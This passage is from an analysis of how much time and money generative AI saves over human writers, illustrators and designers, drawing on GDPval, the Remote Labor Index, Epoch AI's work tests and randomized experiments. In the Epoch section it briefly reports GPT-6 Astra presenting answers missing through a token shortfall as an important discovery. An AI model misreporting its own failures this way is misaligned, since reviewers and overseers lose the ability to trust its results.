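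Printers and sign-makers usually want logos as vector graphics, which describe a picture as shapes and curves so that it stays sharp at any size. GPT-Image-2.6 can deliver these by first making an ordinary picture and then having a language model write the shapes as code. If the code runs to 5,000 tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the two steps together cost about 22 cents and take around 80 seconds.

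### The three products compared

In the human column, the time for the article is based on Mark Twain's writing pace, and the time for the illustration is the 3.2 hours. The ten hours for the logo and the 5,000 tokens of code are assumptions. All three human fees use the illustrator's rate of $62.50 an hour to keep them comparable.

| | Article | Illustration | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's hours | 1,000 ÷ 300 = 3.33 | $200 ÷ $62.50 = 3.2 | 10 (assumed) |
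| Person's fee | 3.33 × $62.50 = $208 | $200 | 10 × $62.50 = $625 |
| Generation time | 2.5 + 1,333 ÷ 71 = 21 seconds | 9 seconds | 9 + 5,000 ÷ 71 = 79 seconds |
| Price of one output | $0.004 + $0.053 = $0.057 | 823 × $0.00003 = $0.0247 | $0.0247 + $0.20 = $0.2247 |
| How many times faster | about 570 | 1,280 | about 460 |
| How many times cheaper | about 3,600 | about 8,100 | about 2,800 |

These ratios are much less exact than they look. Doubling the human hours doubles the ratio. In the hypothetical commission described earlier, the magazine picture of the sleeper took fourteen hours to draw, which would make the generator 5,600 times faster. An illustrator who finishes a small spot drawing in an hour is only 30 times slower than a generator that needs the full two minutes. The fees are just as uncertain. A publisher whose salaried designer costs half as much per hour would see half the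 price advantage.

Still, generative AI is much faster and cheaper in every version of this comparison. Crabapple was right about generation time and the price of a single output, and would have been right even if the figures were several times less favourable to her. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest one exception, a stick figure, which a person can probably draw faster than a model can.

### What the ratios leave out

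In a note to their paper, Tomlinson and colleagues allow one minute for writing the prompt. Adding that minute to the four seconds of generation cuts AI's speed advantage on a page of text from about 790-fold to 47-fold. They leave out revision because both human and generated drafts need it, though it can be extensive. They began their own article with a ChatGPT draft and, by their account, edited it so thoroughly that the AI text became unrecognisable.

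Users also discard many outputs. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises developers to measure failures, retries and the cost per accepted image. That cost is the price of one image divided by the acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs judged good enough to use in place of a professional's work. If each image costs 2.5 cents and one in ten is usable, a usable image costs 25 cents. That is still very little, and the larger expense is having someone review all ten.

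For some subjects, trying again does not help. Everypixel's four reviewers judged GPT Image 2.0 ready for use without retouching in nine of thirteen categories of commercial picture and borderline in three. It failed only on crowd scenes, which further refinement did not fix. OpenAI also warns in its guide that its image models can struggle to place text and other elements precisely or to keep a character the same from one picture to the next. Those faults are serious in a page layout or a picture book but may not matter on a café menu.

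In a more realistic calculation for an editorial illustration, using invented times, an art director spends five minutes on a prompt and generates twelve images one after another at nine seconds each. She looks at each for half a minute, then spends twenty minutes repairing a hand and extending the background.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 5 |
| Generating twelve images | 1.8 |
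| Judging them | 6 |
| Repairing the chosen one | 20 |
| Total | 32.8 |

This is about six times faster than the illustrator's 3.2 hours, rather than 1,280 times. If her time also costs $62.50 an hour, she has spent $34 in time and 30 cents on images, which makes the picture about six times cheaper than the $200 commission, rather than 8,100 times. An instantaneous generator would save her less than two more minutes. The calculation slightly understates the savings from AI, because the 3.2 hours don't include the time a client must spend writing a brief and judging sketches. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of models on whole professional tasks, tries to count such time properly.

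The two products may not be equivalent even after all this work. A designer can usually supply a logo as a file that the client's printer or next designer can edit. GPT-Image-2.6's vector files also have editable shapes and colours, but OpenAI's image-editing service neither accepts nor produces such files. A bakery that wants a thicker ear of wheat in its logo must therefore change the curves in drawing software or generate another logo, which may differ in other ways.

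An illustrator's licence fee can rise with the size of the print run, while the price of a generated image does not. But American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a bakery that merely prompted its logo may be unable to use copyright to stop a rival from copying it, though trade mark law may still help.

Commissioned and generated work also differ in who corrects mistakes. If a commissioned article misquotes someone, the editor can send it back to the writer, who has a reputation to protect and perhaps a contract to honour. An editor who generated the article has to find and fix the misquotation herself. That responsibility adds no expense when the article is correct, so it is easy to leave out of a price comparison.

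### Price, running cost and the price of speed

The machine prices above are what customers pay. The companies don't publish what it costs them to run the models, but Tomlinson and colleagues' estimate for Midjourney gives a rough idea of the electricity cost. Forty seconds on a 400-watt chip uses about 4.5 watt-hours, which costs a twentieth of a cent at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and training, and may or may not leave a profit.

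Prices also change for commercial reasons. Anthropic cut its price per million output tokens from $50 for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2. Google offers limited free use of some text models and uses what people type to improve its products. Chatbot subscribers pay by the month, so another picture within the plan's limits costs them nothing extra, though the company still has to run its chips to make it.

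Companies may be selling some outputs below cost and may eventually charge more. Higher prices would add little to the cost of a single commission. At ten times the present price, the art director's twelve images would cost $3 instead of 30 cents, and her total would rise from about $34 to $37. The increase could matter a great deal to someone who publishes millions of generated pictures.

Another reason running cost cannot fully explain prices is that OpenAI charges different rates for the same model depending on speed. Customers get 30 per cent off eligible GPT-6.2 Astra requests if they allow up to two hours for a response, and 40 per cent off if they can wait eight hours. OpenAI's Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times faster.

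These price lists come closer than an illustrator's fee to pricing speed separately. At present rates, the 1,000-word article costs about 3 cents with an eight-hour wait, 6 cents at the standard speed and 17 cents at the fastest. Some customers must find the extra speed worth paying for, but they may mostly be software companies whose programs make thousands of requests in a row. An editor who needs a single article would save only a few cents by waiting eight hours, and so would have no reason to wait.

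## Tests that count checking and correction

The example of the art director's half-hour with an image generator used invented times for judging and repair. OpenAI collected real times for GDPval, a test of AI models on tasks taken from people's jobs. Two other projects, the Remote Labor Index and a set of trials at the research group Epoch AI, measure how often AI can finish a whole piece of work to the standard a client or employer would expect.

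### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, including editors, journalists and film editors. They don't cover illustrators or graphic designers because the researchers chose the computer-based occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished version.

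AI models attempted 220 of the tasks, and experts from the same occupation ranked the unlabelled human and AI versions. The text could still reveal its source, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so the scores partly reflect personal taste.

The graders judged 47.6 per cent of the outputs from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, to be at least as good as the professional's version. It was particularly strong on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate. GPT-5 made glaring formatting errors in 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files. When the researchers told it to convert its pages to images and inspect them before finishing, the figure fell only to 64 per cent.

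### The time saved by trying AI first

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by giving each task to a model first. The expert waits for the output and reviews it. If it is good enough, the job is finished, and if not, the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is therefore

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs without AI, and w is the acceptance rate. The expert spends M and R on every task, but spends H only on the share of tasks, 1 − w, where the model fails. An output counts as acceptable here if the grader preferred it to the professional's version, which is a demanding standard.

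Professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and other experts checked these reports. Researchers also timed graders on tasks they had not seen before, and found that review took an average of 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, taking about 4.5 minutes, and 39 per cent of its work was accepted. An expert who tries GPT-5 first must still do the other 61 per cent of tasks themselves, so the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times faster than never using GPT-5.

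The expert could also ask the model again after a failure. Each round takes 113.5 minutes, and if every attempt has the same 39 per cent chance of success, the expert needs an average of about 2.6 rounds (1 / 0.39), or 291 minutes. That is 1.39 times faster than working alone. An expert who does the task alone after two failures would average 333 minutes, which is 1.21 times faster.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
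|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The fastest model, GPT-4o, was the least useful. It produced its outputs in little more than a minute, but so few were acceptable that an expert who tried it once per task would have taken about 15 per cent longer than without it. GPT-5 took nearly four times as long to generate its outputs but saved the most time. The three extra minutes made little difference because review took 109 minutes.

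### The break-even point and the ceiling

Trying the model saves time if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives

w > (M + R) / H

With GPT-5's figures, the right-hand side is 113.5 / 404, or 28 per cent. The same threshold applies to second and third attempts, because an expert who has just rejected a draft faces the same choice as at the start. Below 28 per cent, each further attempt loses more time, which is why GPT-4o does much worse with repeated tries than with one.

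Under the formula, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task even if every output were acceptable, so the work could go at most 3.6 times faster. A perfect model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7 times. Amdahl's law applies again here, because AI does not speed up the review.

The cost calculation works the same way. The average task cost $361 in expert time and $86 to review. Each GPT-5 attempt cost about 76 cents, so making the model free would barely lower the total. One attempt reduces the expected cost to $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper, and repeated attempts make the work 1.63 times cheaper. AI saves money if more than 24 per cent of its outputs are accepted. If every first attempt were accepted, the work would be 4.2 times cheaper.

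### How much depends on the assumptions

These results depend heavily on how long review takes and what happens to a rejected draft. The table below changes one assumption at a time, keeping GPT-5's acceptance rate and speed fixed.

| Assumption | Speed-up, one try | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in GDPval | 1.12 | 28% |
| The average task takes a person 9.5 hours | 1.24 | 20% |
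| Human work also needs 109 minutes of review | 1.20 | 22% |
| Review takes 30 minutes | 1.44 | 9% |
| Repairing a rejected draft takes half as long as starting again | 1.71 | 0% |

The 9.5-hour average for the 220 tasks comes from a table of task statistics in the same paper. The speed calculation uses a shorter average, 404 minutes.

Review might take less than 109 minutes in practice. A grader had to read an unfamiliar request and its reference files, compare at least two versions and write a justification. A client who wrote the brief would already know most of what is in the request and files. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time people spend reviewing human work and the chance that human work is bad too. They also think they penalised the models too heavily for needing repeated tries, since an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker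 at reviewing.

The time allowed for repair affects the result most. The researchers call their method "try 1 time, then fix it", but the formula adds the full human time after a failure, as if the expert threw the draft away. If repairs took half as long as starting again, AI would save time even if it never produced an acceptable draft. Waiting and review take about 28 per cent as long as the original job, so AI would still save time in that case if repairs took less than about 72 per cent as long as the job.

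Other omissions make the models look better than they would in practice. The requests contained all the necessary context, whereas clients often leave some of it out. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts who re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs rated roughly 3 per cent of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an insult to a customer. This amounts to a little under 2 per cent of all outputs. If reviewers missed every one, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 saved by a single try.

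The break-even rule helps explain why pictures may be easier to replace than reporting, although a model makes either in seconds. On the earlier figures, generating and looking at an image takes about 40 seconds, while drawing one takes 3.2 hours, so the client saves time if more than about one image in 300 is usable. A person takes about 200 minutes to write a 1,000-word article. If a careful editor needed 80 minutes to check the facts in a generated one, she would have to accept 40 per cent of them to break even. But a glance is enough only for a picture that stands alone. Someone checking a forty-page picture book has to compare every character's face and clothes with the pages before.

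### Better and slower models

OpenAI's models improved at a roughly steady rate on GDPval, and models released since GPT-5 should win more comparisons, though they may also take longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model needed about 40 minutes per task in simulations of a test that requires operating a computer. Those tasks differ from GDPval's, but 40 minutes is a reasonable figure for a slow, thorough model. The next table keeps GDPval's human and review times and assumes three higher acceptance rates.

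| Assumed acceptance rate | Speed-up with 4.5 minutes of generation | Speed-up with 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| 80% | 2.08 | 1.76 |
| 100% | 3.56 | 2.71 |

A slow model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time beats a quick one that succeeds 60 per cent. The table also counts waiting as lost time. An expert who does other work during those 40 minutes loses almost no working time, although the client still waits.

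Acceptance rates will probably rise gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text tasks. They found little evidence that AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, and much more evidence that it improves steadily across many tasks at once. Steady improvement can still change clients' behaviour abruptly, because a client gains nothing from AI as the acceptance rate rises from 10 to 25 per cent, but starts to gain once the rate passes the break-even point.

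### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's tasks are based on real work but were written for a test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses samples of past projects bought from freelancers, mostly on Upwork. The 240 projects include graphic design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. They took people a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

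An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement with written reasons.

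The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six of the 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the centre's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent.

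The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. That figure covers only 218 projects because the American government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent.

With 240 projects, random variation could move a score of 15.8 per cent by four or five points in either direction. The rise since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

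Some of the rise probably came from bigger budgets and better tools. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. If an agent needs most of a day to finish a project, its speed advantage is much smaller than a single picture made in nine seconds would suggest.

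By the break-even rule, if the projects Fable 5 completed successfully were typical in price, trying it on an average project would save 15.8 per cent of $633, or $100. A client who spent the full $150 limit on every project would lose money even before paying someone to check the results, though many attempts will have cost less.

But clients do not have to try AI on every project. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, separating voices from music, report writing, data retrieval, and images such as logos and advertisements. An average acceptance rate across 23 categories, including architecture and mechanical design, is a poor guide to the rate for logos.

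### How the projects failed

At launch, evaluators cited poor quality, such as drawings that looked like a child's, in 45.6 per cent of failures. They cited incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, in 35.7 per cent. They also cited unusable files in 17.6 per cent and inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views, in 14.8 per cent. Some projects failed for more than one reason.

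The failures of 2026 were less obvious. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client needed a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work and discovered the problem later, perhaps when a builder needed the measurements.

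Three evaluators judged each project, with a reported agreement of 94.4 per cent. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the judging was more reliable than GDPval's, where agreement was 71 per cent. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* carries the label "Not enough info".

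### Automated review

AI could save more time if it could also do the reviewing. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the human and AI versions in real applications and assessed whether a client would accept the AI's work. The centre adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for a set of earlier models matched the 3.3 per cent from human reviewers, then tried it on newer models.

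| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must have rejected at least 65 per cent of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, so a client who relied on the judge would usually receive unacceptable work. The centre says this happens because judging a project requires opening the files in professional software and using it competently, which agents still do badly. In the bathroom example, the fake becomes obvious only when someone opens the 3D model.

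The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a client might use such a judge to choose the best of twenty drafts and then check only that draft personally. That would save review time and leave the final decision to the client.

### Short and long projects

In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that took a person less than two hours, and their success declined steadily as tasks became longer. This supports the idea that long projects are harder for AI, which would make illustrators with large commissions safer than those who sell small drawings.

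In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents' success rates were level or slightly higher on work that would take a person longer. The agents sometimes took minutes to do digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The results may differ because the two tests contain different kinds of work. In office tasks, extra hours may mostly mean more documents to reconcile and more chances to make a mistake. In visual work, a person may spend those hours rendering detail, which a generator can do almost as quickly as it makes a plain picture. An illustrator may therefore have little protection from automation on a job that takes forty hours to paint, but might have a good deal if those hours go to revisions with an author. The index cannot test whether revisions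 offer that protection, because it excludes projects that needed direct interaction with a client.

### Epoch AI's work tests

The July scores predate the strongest models of late 2026. Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work, including graphic design. Six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

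*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

For one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still made a graph too crowded to be clear, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. Choosing what to leave out is a large part of a designer's job, and examples alone evidently did not teach the model to do it.

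Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult, but it makes the scores understate how much of the work AI can take over.

Another failure shows why review can take so long. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it.

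In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The results come from a few tasks at one research organisation, where graphic design mostly means explaining data, so they are weak evidence about book covers or advertisements.

### Clients with lower standards

All three tests compare AI with competent professionals who finished the job. For the Remote Labor Index, researchers kept 240 of 550 projects after filtering for completeness, quality and other criteria. But a client who hires a stranger on Upwork has to choose among the bidders and check the work, and sometimes pays for something unusable. Counting that time and money would make AI look better, particularly for small jobs, where choosing a freelancer can take longer than making the drawing.

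Many clients would also accept work weaker than a professional's. In GDPval's follow-up ratings, experts rated about 29 per cent of GPT-5's losing outputs bad or catastrophic, and nearly half acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23 per cent of ratings, they thought the model's version was better. If a client accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic outputs, GPT-5's acceptance rate would rise from 39 to roughly 82 per cent.

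With 109 minutes of review, the work would then go 2.2 times faster instead of 1.12. A client with lower standards would probably also spend less time checking, and with 30 minutes of review the work would go 3.8 times faster. A café owner who wants a picture for a menu gains even more. He needs only a few seconds to decide whether he likes it, so the raw comparison between a minute and several hours is nearly accurate for him.

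## Controlled experiments with writers, designers and audiences

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets AI help, or which readers see a generated work. Any difference between the groups is then probably due to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it. GDPval compared a model's work with a professional's, whereas several of these experiments timed people who had been given AI to work with.

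### Business writing with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. After the first task, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

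The group without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut this by about 11 minutes, or 40 per cent, and raised the average grade from 3.8 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The time saving was 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread between people), and the gain in grades was 0.41. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) were 0.55 to 0.95 for time and 0.23 to 0.59 for grades.

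With ChatGPT, writers who had low grades on the first task improved by one or two points and saved about ten minutes. Writers who had high grades saved the same time but did no better than before. If both use ChatGPT, a client has less reason to pay extra for the stronger writer.

Most participants made few changes to ChatGPT's text. A third submitted it untouched, and those who edited it typically spent only a few minutes on changes such as filling in a placeholder. The edited texts received no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output. Many participants mainly copied a request into a chatbot and copied the answer out, which a client could do without them, although the experiment is usually cited as evidence that AI helps writers.

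The tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because they didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and a short prompt could describe them completely. When Noy and Zhang contacted the participants again two weeks later, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

### Advertisements made with an AI partner

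Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied work that combined words and pictures. In October 2024 they paired 2,234 Americans at random with another person or an AI agent, and gave them 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, write copy, choose stock photographs or generate pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could do everything except submit the finished advertisement. The participants came from the general public, so the results apply only loosely to advertising professionals.

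People with an AI partner submitted about six advertisements each, 50 per cent more than the four or so submitted by each person with a human partner. The confidence interval for the difference was 1.6 to 2.3 advertisements. Two people working together still made more in total than one person with an AI partner, about eight advertisements compared with six.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the agent's work. In the human pairs, both partners had to agree on each advertisement and confirm it before it was submitted, so a person working alone, without the agent, might also have outpaced them. Ju and Aral did not include such a group, and they acknowledge that they cannot say what the agent would add to a solo worker's output.

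Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Advertisements made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher for text but 0.14 points lower for images, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The agent-assisted advertisements were also worded more alike, which could matter to a client who wants several different ideas. The image result may be out of date, because DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o are much weaker than the tools of late 2026.

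Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Advertisements made with an agent performed about as well as the others. The best estimate is that they drew 1 per cent fewer clicks per view, but the data are compatible with anything from 6 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more.

The paper puts more weight on a smaller finding, that the agents' better text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. At the rates on X, this is one extra click for every 26 advertisements. This finding is also less certain than the overall comparison, because the study did not randomize text quality, so advertisements with better text may have differed in other ways.

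### Designers and illustrators against the clock

Timed experiments with professional designers are rare. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which turns a written request into an interactive screen design. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan digital products but usually leave the design to others. Half of each group, chosen at random, used the tool.

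Everyone had to make the same three changes to a social media app: convert it to dark colours, add an item to a menu, and create a comments panel that opened on a click. The table shows the estimated minutes saved, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark colours | −1.4 (1.1) | 3.2 (1.7) |
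| Menu item | 1.2 (1.0) | 4.6 (1.6) |
| Comment panel | 7.7 (2.8) | 15.0 (4.6) |
| All three | 7.5 (3.8) | 22.8 (5.3) |

The tool saved about 20 per cent of the time on average across both groups and all three tasks. The designers clearly saved time only on the comment panel, the hardest task. Their total saving of 17 per cent is barely distinguishable from zero, and another version of the analysis reduced it to three minutes. Stewart and colleagues call it marginally significant in one place and not significant in another.

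The tool saved the product managers 35 per cent of their time and made them 38 percentage points more likely to finish the comment panel. It made up 22 of the roughly 26 minutes by which they trailed the designers without it. This could threaten designers' work more than the designers' own small time saving suggests, because a manager who can change a menu in a few minutes may stop asking a designer to do it.

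But every participant had a picture of the finished design to copy, so they didn't have to decide what the panel should look like or where it should open. Those decisions are a large part of what companies pay designers for. The time estimates also cover only people who finished each task. The tool helped weaker managers finish, which probably brought slower people into the average, so the true time saving for managers may be larger than estimated.

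In graphic design, *Brief2Design* (2026) compared two AI image tools used by 12 working designers, who made an average of four or five images per task. Each image took between two and three and a half minutes, including the time spent thinking, prompting and judging. A generator that takes nine seconds per image would account for well under a tenth of that time.

The most detailed timings for illustration come from a single artist, not a randomised experiment. In *Beyond Generation*, Kawa (2026) compared his work logs for two picture books with 15 illustrations each. The first, which he made by hand in 2020, took 2,163 hours, and the second, which he made with Midjourney, took 320 hours, or 85 per cent less. The main illustrations took 1,204 hours in the first book and 1.2 hours in the second.

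He then spent 235 hours, almost three quarters of the work, retouching the generated pictures by hand. This included 72 hours on making the style consistent from page to page, 61 on continuity between scenes and 44 on faces.

Faster drawing also explains only part of Kawa's saving. If only the drawing time had changed, falling to 1.2 hours, the first book would have taken 960 hours, making it 2.25 times faster rather than nearly seven. The rest came from quicker planning, writing and finishing. AI helped with some of that, but he also had six more years of experience, and the second book may have been easier. He left out the time he spent building his software, and he guided Midjourney with about 200 of his earlier pictures, which a beginner would not have. No outside readers compared the two books.

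### Readers who don't know who wrote the text

Time savings matter to a client only if the audience accepts the work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate the styles of 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions and 20 sample passages by each author. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

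The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public read a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose between them. The writers never judged their own work. The paper reports odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. For example, an odds ratio of 5.42 in favour of AI here means that readers chose the AI passage 70 per cent of the time. The table converts all the results to percentages, with confidence intervals in brackets.

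| Share choosing the AI passage | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary model | 27% (20–35) | 57% (55–59) |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% (52–63) | 70% (68–72) |
| Closer to the author's style, ordinary model | 29% (22–35) | 51% (49–53) |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% (68–79) | 80% (78–82) |

The general public slightly preferred AI writing even before the models were fine-tuned. Experts strongly preferred the human passages at first, but preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a similar contest between 28 writers and AI, with 131 lay judges, and reports a sharper reversal. Experts favoured human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases at first and AI writing in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. The lay judges mostly looked for clear, easy-to-follow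 writing, while the experts paid more attention to narrative voice and the characters' inner lives.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features that experts recognised and disliked, such as frequent clichés. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary models' passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models' passages.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the writers, who had to imitate another author's voice from 20 samples, whereas the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything that author had published. A short passage also doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a plot. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so their average preference is a poor guide to what any particular reader will enjoy.

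Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared costs. The writers would charge about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating that much text cost a median of $81, which is 99.7 per cent less. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a coherent book. If a publisher paid an editor $62.50 an hour for 200 hours to do this, the total would be about $12,600 and the saving would fall to about 50 per cent.

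The researchers argue that these results support the case for market dilution, and that even authors with a distinctive voice may face competition, whereas Judge Chhabria had expected well-known authors to be fairly safe. The experiment shows that a model can write passages many readers prefer to an expert's imitation, but it cannot show that those readers would buy a generated novel instead of one by the author, whose name on the cover is part of the attraction.

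### What a human label is worth

If audiences value human authorship for its own sake, illustrators and writers could keep some of their income even if AI matches the quality of their work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews a large body of research in which people rated the same painting, song or headline lower when they believed a machine had made it. However, giving a rating costs nothing, so people may express a preference that they wouldn't pay for.

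Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether knowing that AI wrote a story changes what readers will give up to finish it. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. A randomly chosen half believed Brown had written it, and the rest knew it came from AI. Participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and read the ending. Because their answers didn't affect the price, participants had no reason to understate or exaggerate what the ending was worth to them.

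The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations but had almost no effect on what people would pay. The two groups' average offers of money differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1 per cent, and their offers of work differed by 2 per cent. The experiment was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than 0.18 standard deviations in either kind of offer. About 37 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference to their offers either.

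This is good evidence that people overstate their loyalty to human writers when only a few cents are at stake, but weaker evidence about what they would buy in a bookshop. The participants were already halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. They also decided in private, whereas someone who buys a print for the living room may enjoy telling guests about the artist.

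*Creative Destruction* (2026), which used games instead of stories, reports a similar result. Consumers would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know which was which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between the two premiums could easily be due to chance. In this study the AI's games were actually different from the human ones, and buyers preferred them, so a human label would have had to make up for a game that buyers liked less.

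Buyers may be more willing to pay a premium for human work in visual art. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. Participants generally could not tell them apart. The school suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's. That might help someone who sells signed prints, but a publisher commissioning a textbook diagram has little reason to pay extra for one made by a person.

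### From faster work to fewer jobs

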